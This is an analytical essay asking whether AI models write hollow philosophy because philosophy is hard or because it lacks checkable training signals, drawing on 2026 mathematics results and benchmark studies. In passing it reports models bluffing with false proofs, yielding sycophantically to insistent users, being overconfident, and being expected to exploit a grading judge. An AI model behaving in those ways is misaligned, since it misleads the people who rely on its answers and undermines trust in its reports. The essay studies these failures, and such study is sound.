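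OpenAI's experimental model scored 35 out of 42 at the same olympiad, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. OpenAI researchers have said in interviews that the model gave no answer to the sixth problem instead of making up a proof. The olympiad doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, so its scoring didn't reward abstaining. If the account is accurate, the model abstained because of how OpenAI trained or ran it. But the account covers only one problem, and OpenAI hasn't published the method.

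A year later, Nvidia's Nemotron system officially entered the 2026 olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that it scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point each on the third and sixth. Its own verifiers had estimated a total of about 32, and the whole discrepancy came from those two problems, so they must have given the two weak proofs about four points together, out of a possible 14. That estimate was too high, but it was still a fairly strong sign that the proofs were incomplete. The system submitted them anyway, which is the right policy in a contest without penalties.

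Language models tend to be lenient when they assess their own work without being trained to do it. In one version of Jiang and colleagues' research system, the agents that proposed mathematical claims also reviewed them, and they rejected three of 831. A separate verifier then re-examined 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20, and one of the seven problems that the system had marked as solved no longer counted. The 206 were not a random sample, and the verifier was also a language model, so the true error rate could be higher or lower. Still, a second check would have caught some of the false claims that a model presents as proved.

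### What remains of the first premise

The difficulty view's first premise is that when a question exceeds a model's ability and the model answers anyway, its answer tends to be hollow. Difficulty explains the failure, but instructions, software and training all seem to affect whether the model reports the failure or answers anyway. ProofCouncil's attempt at the fourth problem also shows that a system can fail on a very hard question and still write something worth reading.

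Training alone could make hollow answers more common in philosophy than in mathematics, even if the questions were equally hard. Suppose that 60% of the questions in each subject are beyond a model's ability. As in the earlier example, it writes hollow text on 80% of the hard questions it tries to answer and on 5% of the easier ones. If it tries to answer every philosophical question, half of its responses will be hollow. If training has taught it to admit failure on half of the hard questions in mathematics, only 26% of its responses there will be hollow. The gap would come entirely from training.

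A defender of the difficulty view can reply that the premise only ever concerned questions the model tries to answer, so evidence about abstention doesn't refute it. A model also can't report a failure it hasn't detected, and detecting one usually gets harder as the problem does. Nemotron's verifiers graded accurately on the four problems it solved and too generously on the two it didn't. Most importantly, nobody has shown that current models abstain more readily in mathematics than in philosophy. On IMProofBench they hardly ever abstained, even on open research questions. If they bluff equally readily in both subjects, something other than readiness to bluff must explain the difference in hollow output, and difficulty could be that explanation.

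The reply saves the premise only while that equality holds, and it may not last. Developers can reward honest self-assessment in mathematics because they can build graders that recognise most false proofs, but they have no comparably reliable grader for philosophical arguments. The more they use such training in mathematics, the less safe it is to attribute a difference between the two subjects to difficulty alone.

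## Whether philosophy is harder than the mathematics AI now solves

The difficulty view's second premise is that philosophy questions exceed models' abilities more often than the mathematics questions people compare them with. That was easy to believe when people compared philosophy with calculus exercises or school olympiad problems. In 2026 models began to solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, so anyone who now calls philosophy harder has to specify which mathematics they mean.

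### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's claim about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The problem was 80 years old (Schneier 2026, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*).

At the start of August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the batch of results that Gowers wrote about. They came from an internal version of a model called Astra. One result disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, the claim that certain groups are uniquely determined by algebras built from them. OpenAI first said that there had been no progress on the main questions for at least a decade, but later corrected this wording. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

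On September 8, OpenAI announced that it had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down when the flow starts out smooth. The problem had been one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize, since 2000.

On October 6 the company released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes some of the largest. One proves the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which restricts where a function linked to the prime numbers can equal zero. Another shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known the same about whole-number solutions since 1970.

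The full Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that it concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers. Unlike the similar-looking determinant, the permanent needs a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

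### The argument against the difficulty view

Experts can solve the Aunt Dahlia puzzle in a few minutes, while generations of mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Judged by how long experts take and how often they fail, the mathematics is far harder. If difficulty in general caused hollow text, models that can do this mathematics should seldom write hollow answers to ordinary philosophy questions. If they still do, something other than general difficulty must be the cause.

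This argument doesn't cover the big philosophical questions. Philosophers had tried and failed to settle the problem of free will long before anyone stated the Riemann hypothesis, so a defender of the difficulty explanation can still say that free will is the harder problem.

The argument also works only if the theorems and the hollow answers come from comparable models. Opus 4, which gave the "smuggling" answer, is a 2025 model, and OpenAI had not released the model behind the October manuscripts, so philosophers couldn't try it. A defender of the difficulty view could say that a model good enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis would immediately identify what was wrong with Aunt Dahlia's argument. The difficulty view predicts this, so an older model's failures on easy philosophy don't count against it when the theorems come from a newer model.

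Models may also have used much more computation on the mathematics. According to OpenAI, the average October result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. A chatbot's answer to a question about free will normally uses a tiny fraction of that. Some philosophical output may be hollow simply because the model reasoned too briefly, although longer reasoning typically didn't help the models that graded arguments in work by Cooper and colleagues.

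### A selected minority

Headlines about solved problems leave out the failures. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results, or about 9%. It claims full solutions for 63% of the groups, or about 6% of the problems posed. Another 27% of the groups settle special cases. The shares of problems are approximate because a group may not correspond to exactly one problem. In August, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success (Zvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many.

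A defender can therefore say that difficulty still defeats models on most open mathematics, as it does in philosophy. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that AI can now solve whatever mathematicians ask it. It is weaker against the argument about ordinary philosophy, which doesn't depend on the success rate, because a model that can solve even a few open problems should have no trouble with much easier work.

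The selection would matter more if the solved problems had only looked hard. Schneier argued in August that some of AI's results were counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, and that the others applied known techniques that specialists either didn't know or hadn't thought of using. Most mathematicians believed the unit distance conjecture, for example, so they tried to prove it. The counterexample used algebraic number theory, and Schneier thinks an expert in that field who had looked for one would probably have succeeded. If so, the 80 years the problem stayed open are a poor measure of its difficulty.

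By autumn this explanation accounted for less of the evidence. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 groups. Many of the other proofs may still recombine known ideas, but that can be hard too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two completely different problems and calls those solutions "deeply creative".

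Mathematicians had given the Riemann hypothesis plenty of attention, and experts had judged it hard before a model solved it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof. Experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. These advance estimates are valuable because people often judge a problem's difficulty by looking at the finished proof, as Daniel Litt told Epoch AI early in 2026. He warned that this leads to moving the goalposts when the proof comes from a model. Judging difficulty this way would also make the difficulty view circular, since every problem a model solved would then count as easy.

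The Riemann proof is weak evidence in another way, because a mathematician helped to find it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards certain approaches, although he says that it far surpassed him in the final stages. Most of the October results had no such guidance, but the origin of some of those problems is less clear. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. If it did, those problems have no history of failed human attempts to show that they were hard.

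### The attempts nobody has seen

OpenAI has released no account of what the model wrote about the thousands of problems it didn't solve. The company has published the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's work for only ten results, all of them successes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants it to publish the unsolved problems as well, because "that is how open science works".

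The attempts themselves would be even more useful, because one model produced both the successes and the failures, following mostly one procedure. Reading the failures would show whether they are mostly hollow, as the difficulty view predicts, or contain work a mathematician could use.

Mathematicians could estimate what share of the failed attempts are hollow by reading a random sample. If they judged 30 out of 100 to be hollow, the true share would probably lie between about 21% and 39%. They would learn less about abstention, because the prompt instructed the model to present a full solution even to an open problem.

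For now, the manuscripts that OpenAI had to correct are the closest thing to a sample of failures. It withdrew three on October 7 because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an outdated citation among the changes. A wrong sign is an ordinary error, and a repairable proof is not hollow. But OpenAI had already chosen these manuscripts as worth publishing, so they probably look much better than the attempts it left out.

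Hollow mathematics exists outside that collection. Litt counted 12 or 13 papers posted in September and October 2025 that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, in the title or abstract. All but one were nonsense, and the style convinced him that language models had written them. The worst paper had a reasonable, interesting introduction, and he had to read to the middle to find statements that made no sense.

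A year later, OpenAI's release included a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects. The topic had recently attracted empty papers, and the difficulty view would predict sound work on it as models improved. But training in mathematics had presumably also improved, and the people who posted the empty papers probably used models far less carefully than OpenAI did.

### Precise questions

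Mathematical problems usually come with a precise statement. Leech and colleagues note that the quasi-Riemann result can be stated in nine lines of Lean. Someone who asks whether people have free will hasn't yet said what would count as having it, and working that out may be most of the task. Perhaps models can answer extremely hard questions, but only after a person has made them precise.

There is some evidence that finding the right question was part of the difficulty in mathematics. After OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Alpöge gave the same problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five of them within a day. The model evidently already had the ability to solve those five, but nobody had pointed it at them. Gowers found GPT-5 reliable on well-defined subproblems but much less reliable on rough ideas, which suggests that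 vagueness causes trouble within mathematics too.

Somebody still has to check that a precise statement matches what people meant. A Lean certificate shows that a proof establishes the formal statement, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the October statements matched the original problems. The specialists had checked this match for the Riemann hypothesis. Philosophers do similar work when they ask whether a definition of knowledge or manipulation captures the idea they started with, but they have no original statement to compare it with.

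Vagueness could therefore explain many hollow essays on large questions, though perhaps only because it kept such questions out of RLVR. It doesn't explain the Aunt Dahlia answer, because that puzzle is three sentences long and the task is to find one mistake. Much ordinary philosophy is just as precise, and the new mathematics is the strongest evidence against the difficulty view in these cases.

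### No agreed method

A defender might instead say that philosophy is hard because nobody agrees on how to settle its questions, a kind of difficulty that years of failure don't measure. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* draws a related distinction, predicting that AI will go furthest in deductive fields, such as pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, and have more difficulty in those that depend on experiments. In physics, for example, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

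Philosophy doesn't fit this scale well. It relies heavily on deduction and seldom needs a laboratory, so it ought to be close to mathematics, but it lacks starting points that everyone accepts. If philosophical output is still hollow, then it isn't enough for a field to be deductive, and agreement about premises must matter too.

That agreement could matter because it makes training possible. Several readers take this training-signal view in the comments under *Slopocalypse* (2026), by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit. One credits AI's success to the axioms and formal language of mathematics. Another says that mathematicians can tell relatively easily whether a result is correct, which makes "objective training easier".

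But the lack of a method could also hurt a model while it is answering, however it was trained. A model working on a theorem for three hours can test its steps and discard the ones that fail. Zvi reports that the published summaries show the October model putting much of its effort into verification. In philosophy, a model may be unable to distinguish a good objection from one that only sounds good, and then a longer search only gives it more plausible-sounding objections to choose from. This is a real difficulty, and it could explain why models find a five-minute puzzle harder than a theorem.

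But human philosophers have the same handicap, and the three experts who rated the replies about Aunt Dahlia still gave nearly identical scores. A defender who says models can't recognise a good philosophical move needs to explain the difference between models and people, and training is an obvious candidate.

Difficulty could still determine which questions a model fails within each subject. The open problems OpenAI's model failed to solve may well have been harder than the ones it solved, and models may fail on free will more often than on Aunt Dahlia. But the 2026 results make it hard to believe that a single scale, based on what people find difficult, covers both subjects. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematics problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, which most couples manage without special training.

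### Correct but unreadable

Many mathematicians complained about the writing in the October manuscripts, and their complaints resemble those made about AI philosophy. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee describes a colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

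The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems, shows why this is a different complaint. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, says in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and complains that it mentions earlier results without explaining their use. But the proof has a Lean certificate, so every step follows even if an expert can't see why from the text.

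The reply about Aunt Dahlia that Opus 4 admired had the opposite fault, since it was clear but worthless. If mathematicians had judged the Unique Games manuscript only by its prose, they might have rejected the solution to a problem that some of them had spent their careers on.

A correct proof can also contain a lot of unnecessary material. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which he described as full of garbage. According to Defector, people soon shortened it to 300,000 lines, and with extreme compression to 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. The remaining lines still proved the hypothesis, whereas a hollow essay cut in the same way would have nothing left.

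A reader may follow each step of a proof without understanding it. Henry Yuen, whose 2016 theorem was the starting point for one of the August results, thought he might check the calculations in an afternoon and still not know why anyone would have tried that approach. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments in his own proof. People can supply some of the missing explanation afterwards, as they did when they rewrote the unit distance proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how experts unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof. They could do so in both cases because the manuscripts contained an argument to explain.

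Readers of philosophy have no equivalent of Lean for checking whether an obscure passage is worth the effort. Some obscure AI philosophy might contain a good argument that nobody has had the patience to extract, although people usually complain about text that reads smoothly. Mathematicians face the same uncertainty with the 58% of October's results that came without a Lean certificate. Until somebody works through one of those proofs, a baffling paragraph in it could be a valid step that the model explained badly or no argument at all.

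## Easy philosophical tasks and studies that vary how checkable an answer is

If philosophical output is hollow because philosophy is hard, models should do well at philosophical tasks that people find easy. The best evidence comes from the dataset that contains the Aunt Dahlia puzzle, because experts did the same task as the models. Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of 442 arguments for it, covering ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, politics, AI safety and other subjects. They adapted most of the arguments from books, magazines, blogs and online forums, and took 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques.

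### Judging 951 critiques

The experts judged how well each critique worked, not whether the argument's conclusion was true. Two people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that a particular objection to it fails. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, and one of them, Emery Cooper, rated nearly every critique. They scored critiques on centrality, clarity, dead weight, strength (how successfully the critique attacks its target), correctness (how far its claims are true) and whether they kept to a single issue, and gave each an overall score from 0 to 1. For short texts this took 5 to 15 minutes on average, so the task is easy if difficulty is measured by how much time an expert needs.

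The main test of a model was whether it ranked critiques of the same argument in the same order as Cooper. If she gave one critique 0.9 and another 0.2, a model that reversed their order got an error of 0.7, the difference between her scores. A tie got half that error, and the correct order got no error. Random ratings produce an average error of 0.173. GPT-5 had the lowest error, 0.080. Claude Opus 4 had 0.099 and GPT-4o 0.146, while the smallest version of GPT-4.1 did no better than chance. GPT-5 disagreed with the human experts more than they disagreed with each other.

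Newer and larger models generally made better judgments, and they ranked in much the same order as on tests of other abilities. This gives some support to the difficulty view, which predicts that models become able to do easy philosophy as their general ability grows. But even the best model of 2025 made many mistakes on tasks that took an expert a few minutes, which the view doesn't predict.

The size of the error is hard to interpret. Cooper and colleagues deliberately added critiques on which the best model judges disagreed, and some that those judges rated too highly, so the dataset contains more cases that models are likely to misjudge than ordinary philosophical reading does. But the long critiques that the researchers wrote were almost always strong, and the model-written ones were disproportionately weak, so a model could score quite well just by recognising whether a researcher or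 a model had written each critique.

Letting models reason at length before they answered made little difference:

| Model | Error without extended reasoning | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

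The margin of error on each figure is about 0.02, so none of these differences means much. Cooper and colleagues had expected longer reasoning to help. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to verify, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If they are right, the result supports the training-signal view.

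It may not hold for newer models, though. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a small test in which Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, had an error of 0.065 when it answered immediately and 0.050 when it reasoned first. Either developers have since found ways to train reasoning that carries over better, or a more capable model makes better use of the same training.

### Was the Aunt Dahlia puzzle easy?

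The moral claim is in the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The critique that Opus 4 praised looks for it in the first premise, which only reports what she believes about Bertie.

Opus 4's assessment came close to this point. It called the first premise "grammatically descriptive" but then decided that the content of the belief made the premise moral. It went on to praise the critique as "focused, devastating" and give it full marks for correctness, while the experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.2.

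The experts' agreement suggests that this case was easy, but it may have been easy only for experts. The word "ought" appears in the harmless premise, while the premise that carries the moral claim contains no moral vocabulary and commits anyone to a moral view only in combination with the other. A hurried reader could easily make the same mistake as Opus 4, and Cooper and colleagues didn't test students or other lay readers. Still, judging the critique is easier than solving the puzzle, because a judge who notices that reporting a belief is different from asserting it can reject the critique without knowing what is really wrong with the argument.

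Cooper and colleagues describe the failure as fairly typical, in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. Models that were shown some examples first could reason more thoroughly and avoid some, but not all, of these failures. Where this worked, the model already had the ability it needed. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) supports the same idea. Models had shown limited moral reasoning on an earlier benchmark, but when researchers drew out the models' knowledge in better ways, even some smaller models performed well on the four abilities they tested.

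These results count modestly against the difficulty view. If a few examples turn a bad answer into a good one, the question was within the model's ability, and Carlsmith's distinction between having an ability and being disposed to use it describes the failure better. The training-signal view can explain the missing disposition, but so can a prompt that left the task unclear.

### Adding the missing signal

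A more direct test of the training-signal view is to give a model feedback on philosophical arguments and see what changes. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* did this with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. The study trained it to predict the experts' ratings of critiques, then tested it on critiques it hadn't seen.

On one such test, the model's error was 0.111 before training. It fell to 0.076 after three passes through 343 rated critiques. In a longer run, with twelve passes through 262 of those critiques, it fell to 0.053. The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and the model improved every time.

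Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. Before training, the model gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless, and to 10% of equally bad critiques written by people. After training, it gave none of these critiques such a high score. Perhaps the untrained model scored fluent, confident prose as if it were good argument. The dataset also included some model-written critiques because other models had overrated them, which could account for part of the difference between model-written and human critiques. The gains survived when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't just memorised the phrasing of bad ones.

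This is the strongest evidence for the training-signal view from any of these tests of philosophy. Training the model didn't make the critiques any easier for people, so their intrinsic difficulty can't explain why the model got so much better at judging them. Experts could judge the critiques in minutes, but the model needed special practice to do so, even though it was already good at mathematics. A defender of the difficulty view could reply that practice helps at any task, including hard mathematics, but that doesn't explain why the model needed it for these critiques.

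Cooper rated nearly every critique in the dataset, so some of what the model learned may be her personal standards. It also learned only to judge arguments, not to write them. The researchers suggest using such a judge to train a model to write arguments, but they expect that model would learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

### Judging and writing

The complaint about hollow philosophy is mostly about what models write, and a model that judges arguments poorly might still write good ones. Cooper and colleagues' raters saw some of this when models occasionally made a correct point in a critique, seemingly by accident, and then added text showing that they hadn't understood it. The added text is hollow, but the critique as a whole is only partly so because it still contains a correct point.

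*The Counterexample Game* (2026) tests writing more directly, using one of philosophy's oldest methods. A model proposes a definition of a concept, looks for a case that it wrongly includes or excludes, revises the definition and repeats the process. For example, if the definition of a bachelor is "an unmarried man", the pope is a plausible counterexample, and the model might add that a bachelor must be free to marry.

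Human experts rejected many of the models' counterexamples. A language model judge accepted about twice as many as the experts did, similar to Qwen's lenient judgments of bad critiques. Repeating the cycle made the definitions longer but no more accurate, which is close to what people mean by hollow output.

Defining a concept can be extremely hard, and philosophers still disagree about how to define knowledge after centuries. The models' lack of progress over many rounds could therefore reflect difficulty. Finding one valid counterexample to a crude definition is much easier, so the models' invalid counterexamples are stronger evidence against the difficulty explanation. That evidence is still weak, because nobody compared the models with students or with mathematics problems of similar difficulty.

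Philosophy Bench, a 2026 test covered in The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, measures which moral outlook a model acts on, not how well it argues. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces separate tasks for understanding a theory of law and for applying it in legal reasoning. This distinction matters for hollowness because a model can describe a theory accurately from its pretraining and still be unable to use it.

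### Philosophy with an answer key

If missing checks are the problem, models should do better in the parts of philosophy that have definite answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison. The index, published in August, combines three tests. The largest is an expanded version of the dataset of rated critiques, which now contains 1,461 critiques.

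Another test has 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory. They concern situations in which an agent's choice gives information about what similar agents, such as copies of itself, will do. The questions have objectively correct answers, and a second expert checked each one. According to Epoch AI, random guessing would get 40% right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98%.

The score on the rated critiques is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Epoch AI explains that the test's makers put the highest realistic score at about 85 because experts' ratings vary. So within philosophy, and partly within decision theory itself, models have almost mastered the test with an answer key, but even the best still score well below 85 on the test without one.

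The training-signal view predicts this pattern, but the pattern supports it only moderately. Answering a question that has one indisputable answer may also be easier for people than judging a loose argument about free will, and the researchers didn't measure how long experts took on each. Choosing among listed answers is also easier than rating a critique on a continuous scale.

The remaining test in the index measures consistency. For example, a model shouldn't assign a higher probability to two claims both being true than to either one alone. A program can check this automatically, so developers could reward it in training, yet the best models are well short of perfect here too, which shows that being easy to check doesn't guarantee good performance. The training-signal view can explain this result only if developers haven't trained models for this kind of consistency, which is plausible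 but unconfirmed.

Scores on the whole index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the ceiling on the rated critiques in about a year. If that happens without much training on philosophical feedback, it will support the difficulty view, or at least show that skills from other subjects carry over to philosophy. But developers seldom publish what they train on, so outsiders may not be able to tell.

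### Marks for essays

A more natural test would compare a model's philosophy essays with students' essays. The nearest graded comparisons come from other subjects and involve older models. In *ChatGPT versus human essayists*, Revell, Yeadon and colleagues had markers assess essays analysing Old English poetry. On the standard British scale, AI essays averaged 60.5 and essays by first-year Oxford students averaged 63.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays* (2024), AI essays averaged 65.7 and human essays 66.9, across 300 marks.

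Interpreting a poem has no answer key, yet models came close to good students at a beginner's level. This slightly favours the difficulty view. But a mark for a whole essay also reflects structure, clear prose and knowledge of the subject, all of which a model can learn in pretraining. A marker could give 60 to an essay whose central argument is empty, particularly if many first-year students write such essays.

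In the July 2026 guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog rates models' answers to philosophical questions above those of most undergraduates but below those of doctoral students and professional philosophers. This is one person's impression, not the result of blind marking. If it is accurate, models handle undergraduate philosophy reasonably well and fall behind when the work gets harder, as the difficulty view predicts. But the same models can prove theorems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. They rank much higher relative to people in mathematics than in philosophy, and difficulty for people doesn't explain that gap.

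The AI Philosophy Competition will provide expert judgments of whole essays, though it has no student essays for comparison. Brian Leiter points out in his blog post *AI Philosophy Competition* that the judges lean towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, where one might expect models to do better. If the best entries are mostly in formal areas, that would fit the training-signal view, but the choice of judges could also explain it. The entrants' reports on their methods may be as informative as the results. One commenter on the competition's announcement predicts that the winning methods will mostly patch shortcomings that AI companies will fix anyway.

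### Giving in to a confident user

Tests of philosophy can't easily separate difficulty from checkability, because the two usually vary together. A study of how models respond to pressure comes closer, although it isn't about philosophy. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 200 questions with the models' reasoning switched off. After each answer, a simulated user pushed for a particular response three times, more insistently each time. For questions with a known answer, the response the user pushed for was always wrong.

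The researchers varied how much work it took to refute the user's claim. In a logic puzzle about who owns which pet, the user might insist that the Dane owns the dog. A single clue may contradict this, or the model may have to combine many clues to find a contradiction. A program calculated the smallest number of clues needed to refute each claim. Twelve puzzles came with both an easily refuted claim and one that was hard to refute, so the clues were identical and only the question changed.

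This table shows how often the models ended up endorsing what the user had pushed, leaving out conversations in which they had agreed from the start:

| What the user pushed | How a model could check it | Share endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact | Recall the right one | 1.3% |
| A wrong puzzle answer, easily refuted | Use one clue | 6.4% |
| A wrong puzzle answer, costly to refute | Combine 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
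| An exact value for something unknowable | No check exists | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy question | No check exists | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | No check exists | 77.0% |

When refuting the user took 12 or 16 clues, the models gave in 48% of the time, mostly because they couldn't solve the problem. On these puzzles, they endorsed the wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about questions they usually failed, but in only 3.5% about those they could reliably solve. Petrov and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference when they asked models to prove false theorems.

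Yang and colleagues reran two of the models with maximum reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna went from solving 24% of the demanding puzzle questions to 98%, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 70% to all except some large problems on which it ran out of space. Neither model gave in on any puzzle in these runs.

The puzzle results favour the difficulty view quite strongly. A program could verify the answer to every puzzle, so developers could have rewarded correct answers to all of them. The difficulty of checking the claim during the conversation varied, and the models gave in more often when the claim was harder for them to check.

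The results on questions that nobody can check suggest that training affects the rate of endorsement, which ranged from 8% to 77% even though the questions were all equally uncheckable. On contested policies, Grok 4.3 took the user's side in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute such differences to rules that developers train into their models, such as staying neutral in politics. Training can therefore make a model firm even where no answer key exists. This counts against the view that developers can only teach what they can automatically verify, although a judge can recognise neutrality far more easily than a good argument.

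More reasoning also helped less reliably on these questions. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed 25% of personal choices, down from 44%, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at about 90%. These percentages are not error rates, because agreeing with someone's plan can be sensible.

Giving in isn't the same as writing hollow text, so the study bears on hollow philosophy only indirectly. Models rarely accepted a claim that a single clue contradicted, even under pressure, and in the Aunt Dahlia case, one observation is likewise enough to refute the critique that Opus 4 admired. But the puzzle's clues are all on the page, whereas Opus 4 had to supply the distinction between reporting a belief and asserting it. A philosophical task can take very few steps and still be hard for a model if nothing in the text indicates which step to take.

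### Confidence across subjects

Tests that cover many subjects might show whether models are more overconfident in philosophy than in mathematics. The best known is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled with nearly a thousand contributors. They report accuracy by subject, but those figures can't settle this. They rejected questions that leading models could already answer, so even a subject that models found easy is represented only by questions those models got wrong. The exam also excluded open-ended questions and matters of interpretation, so any remaining philosophy questions had short answers that a computer could grade, just like the mathematics questions.

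The exam is more useful as evidence about checkable questions that are too hard. Each model had to say how confident it was in its answer. OpenAI's o1 got 8% right, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 83 percentage points, so it was typically around 90% sure of answers that were nearly always wrong. All eight models in the main results had gaps above 70 points. These models are from early 2025 or before, but their results show that overconfidence also occurred in subjects with an answer key. This supports the difficulty view's claim that models bluff when a question is beyond their ability. It is weak evidence about hollowness, because a short wrong answer is an error rather than hollow writing.

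*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested fifteen newer models and one human using the Brier score, which squares the gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who always says 25% and is right a quarter of the time scores 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, at 83%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best-calibrated confidence, with a score of 0.103. This suggests that answering correctly and judging how likely one is to be right are somewhat separate skills, and that developers could train one without the other.

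Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the mathematics questions. The training-signal view predicts this good calibration, but the questions were also easy. The human tester got 88% of them right, compared with 28% of the questions labelled "unknowable". Even if models were badly overconfident on the unknowable questions, the comparison would have the same flaw as comparing calculus exercises with essays on free will, because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty as well as in how checkable their answers are.

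## How to compare mathematics and philosophy at equal difficulty

Difficulty alone can produce a large gap in hollow output between two subjects, so a fair test of the two explanations needs mathematics and philosophy questions that are equally hard. Suppose that in both subjects a model gives hollow answers to 5% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. If 10% of the mathematics questions and 80% of the philosophy questions are hard, the overall hollow rates are 10.5% in mathematics (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%) and 49% in philosophy (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 60%). The gap disappears if a researcher compares easy questions with easy ones and hard questions with hard ones.

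Now suppose philosophy does have a problem apart from difficulty, and 30% of its easy questions and 65% of its hard ones get hollow answers. The overall share of hollow philosophy answers rises to 58%.

| | Mathematics | Philosophy, no special problem | Philosophy, special problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow when easy | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Hollow when hard | 60% | 60% | 65% |
| Share of hard questions | 10% | 80% | 80% |
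| Total hollow | 10.5% | 49% | 58% |

The two philosophy columns have similar totals, but matching the questions by difficulty shows how they differ. In the last column, a gap of 25 percentage points remains among the easy questions and 5 points among the hard ones.

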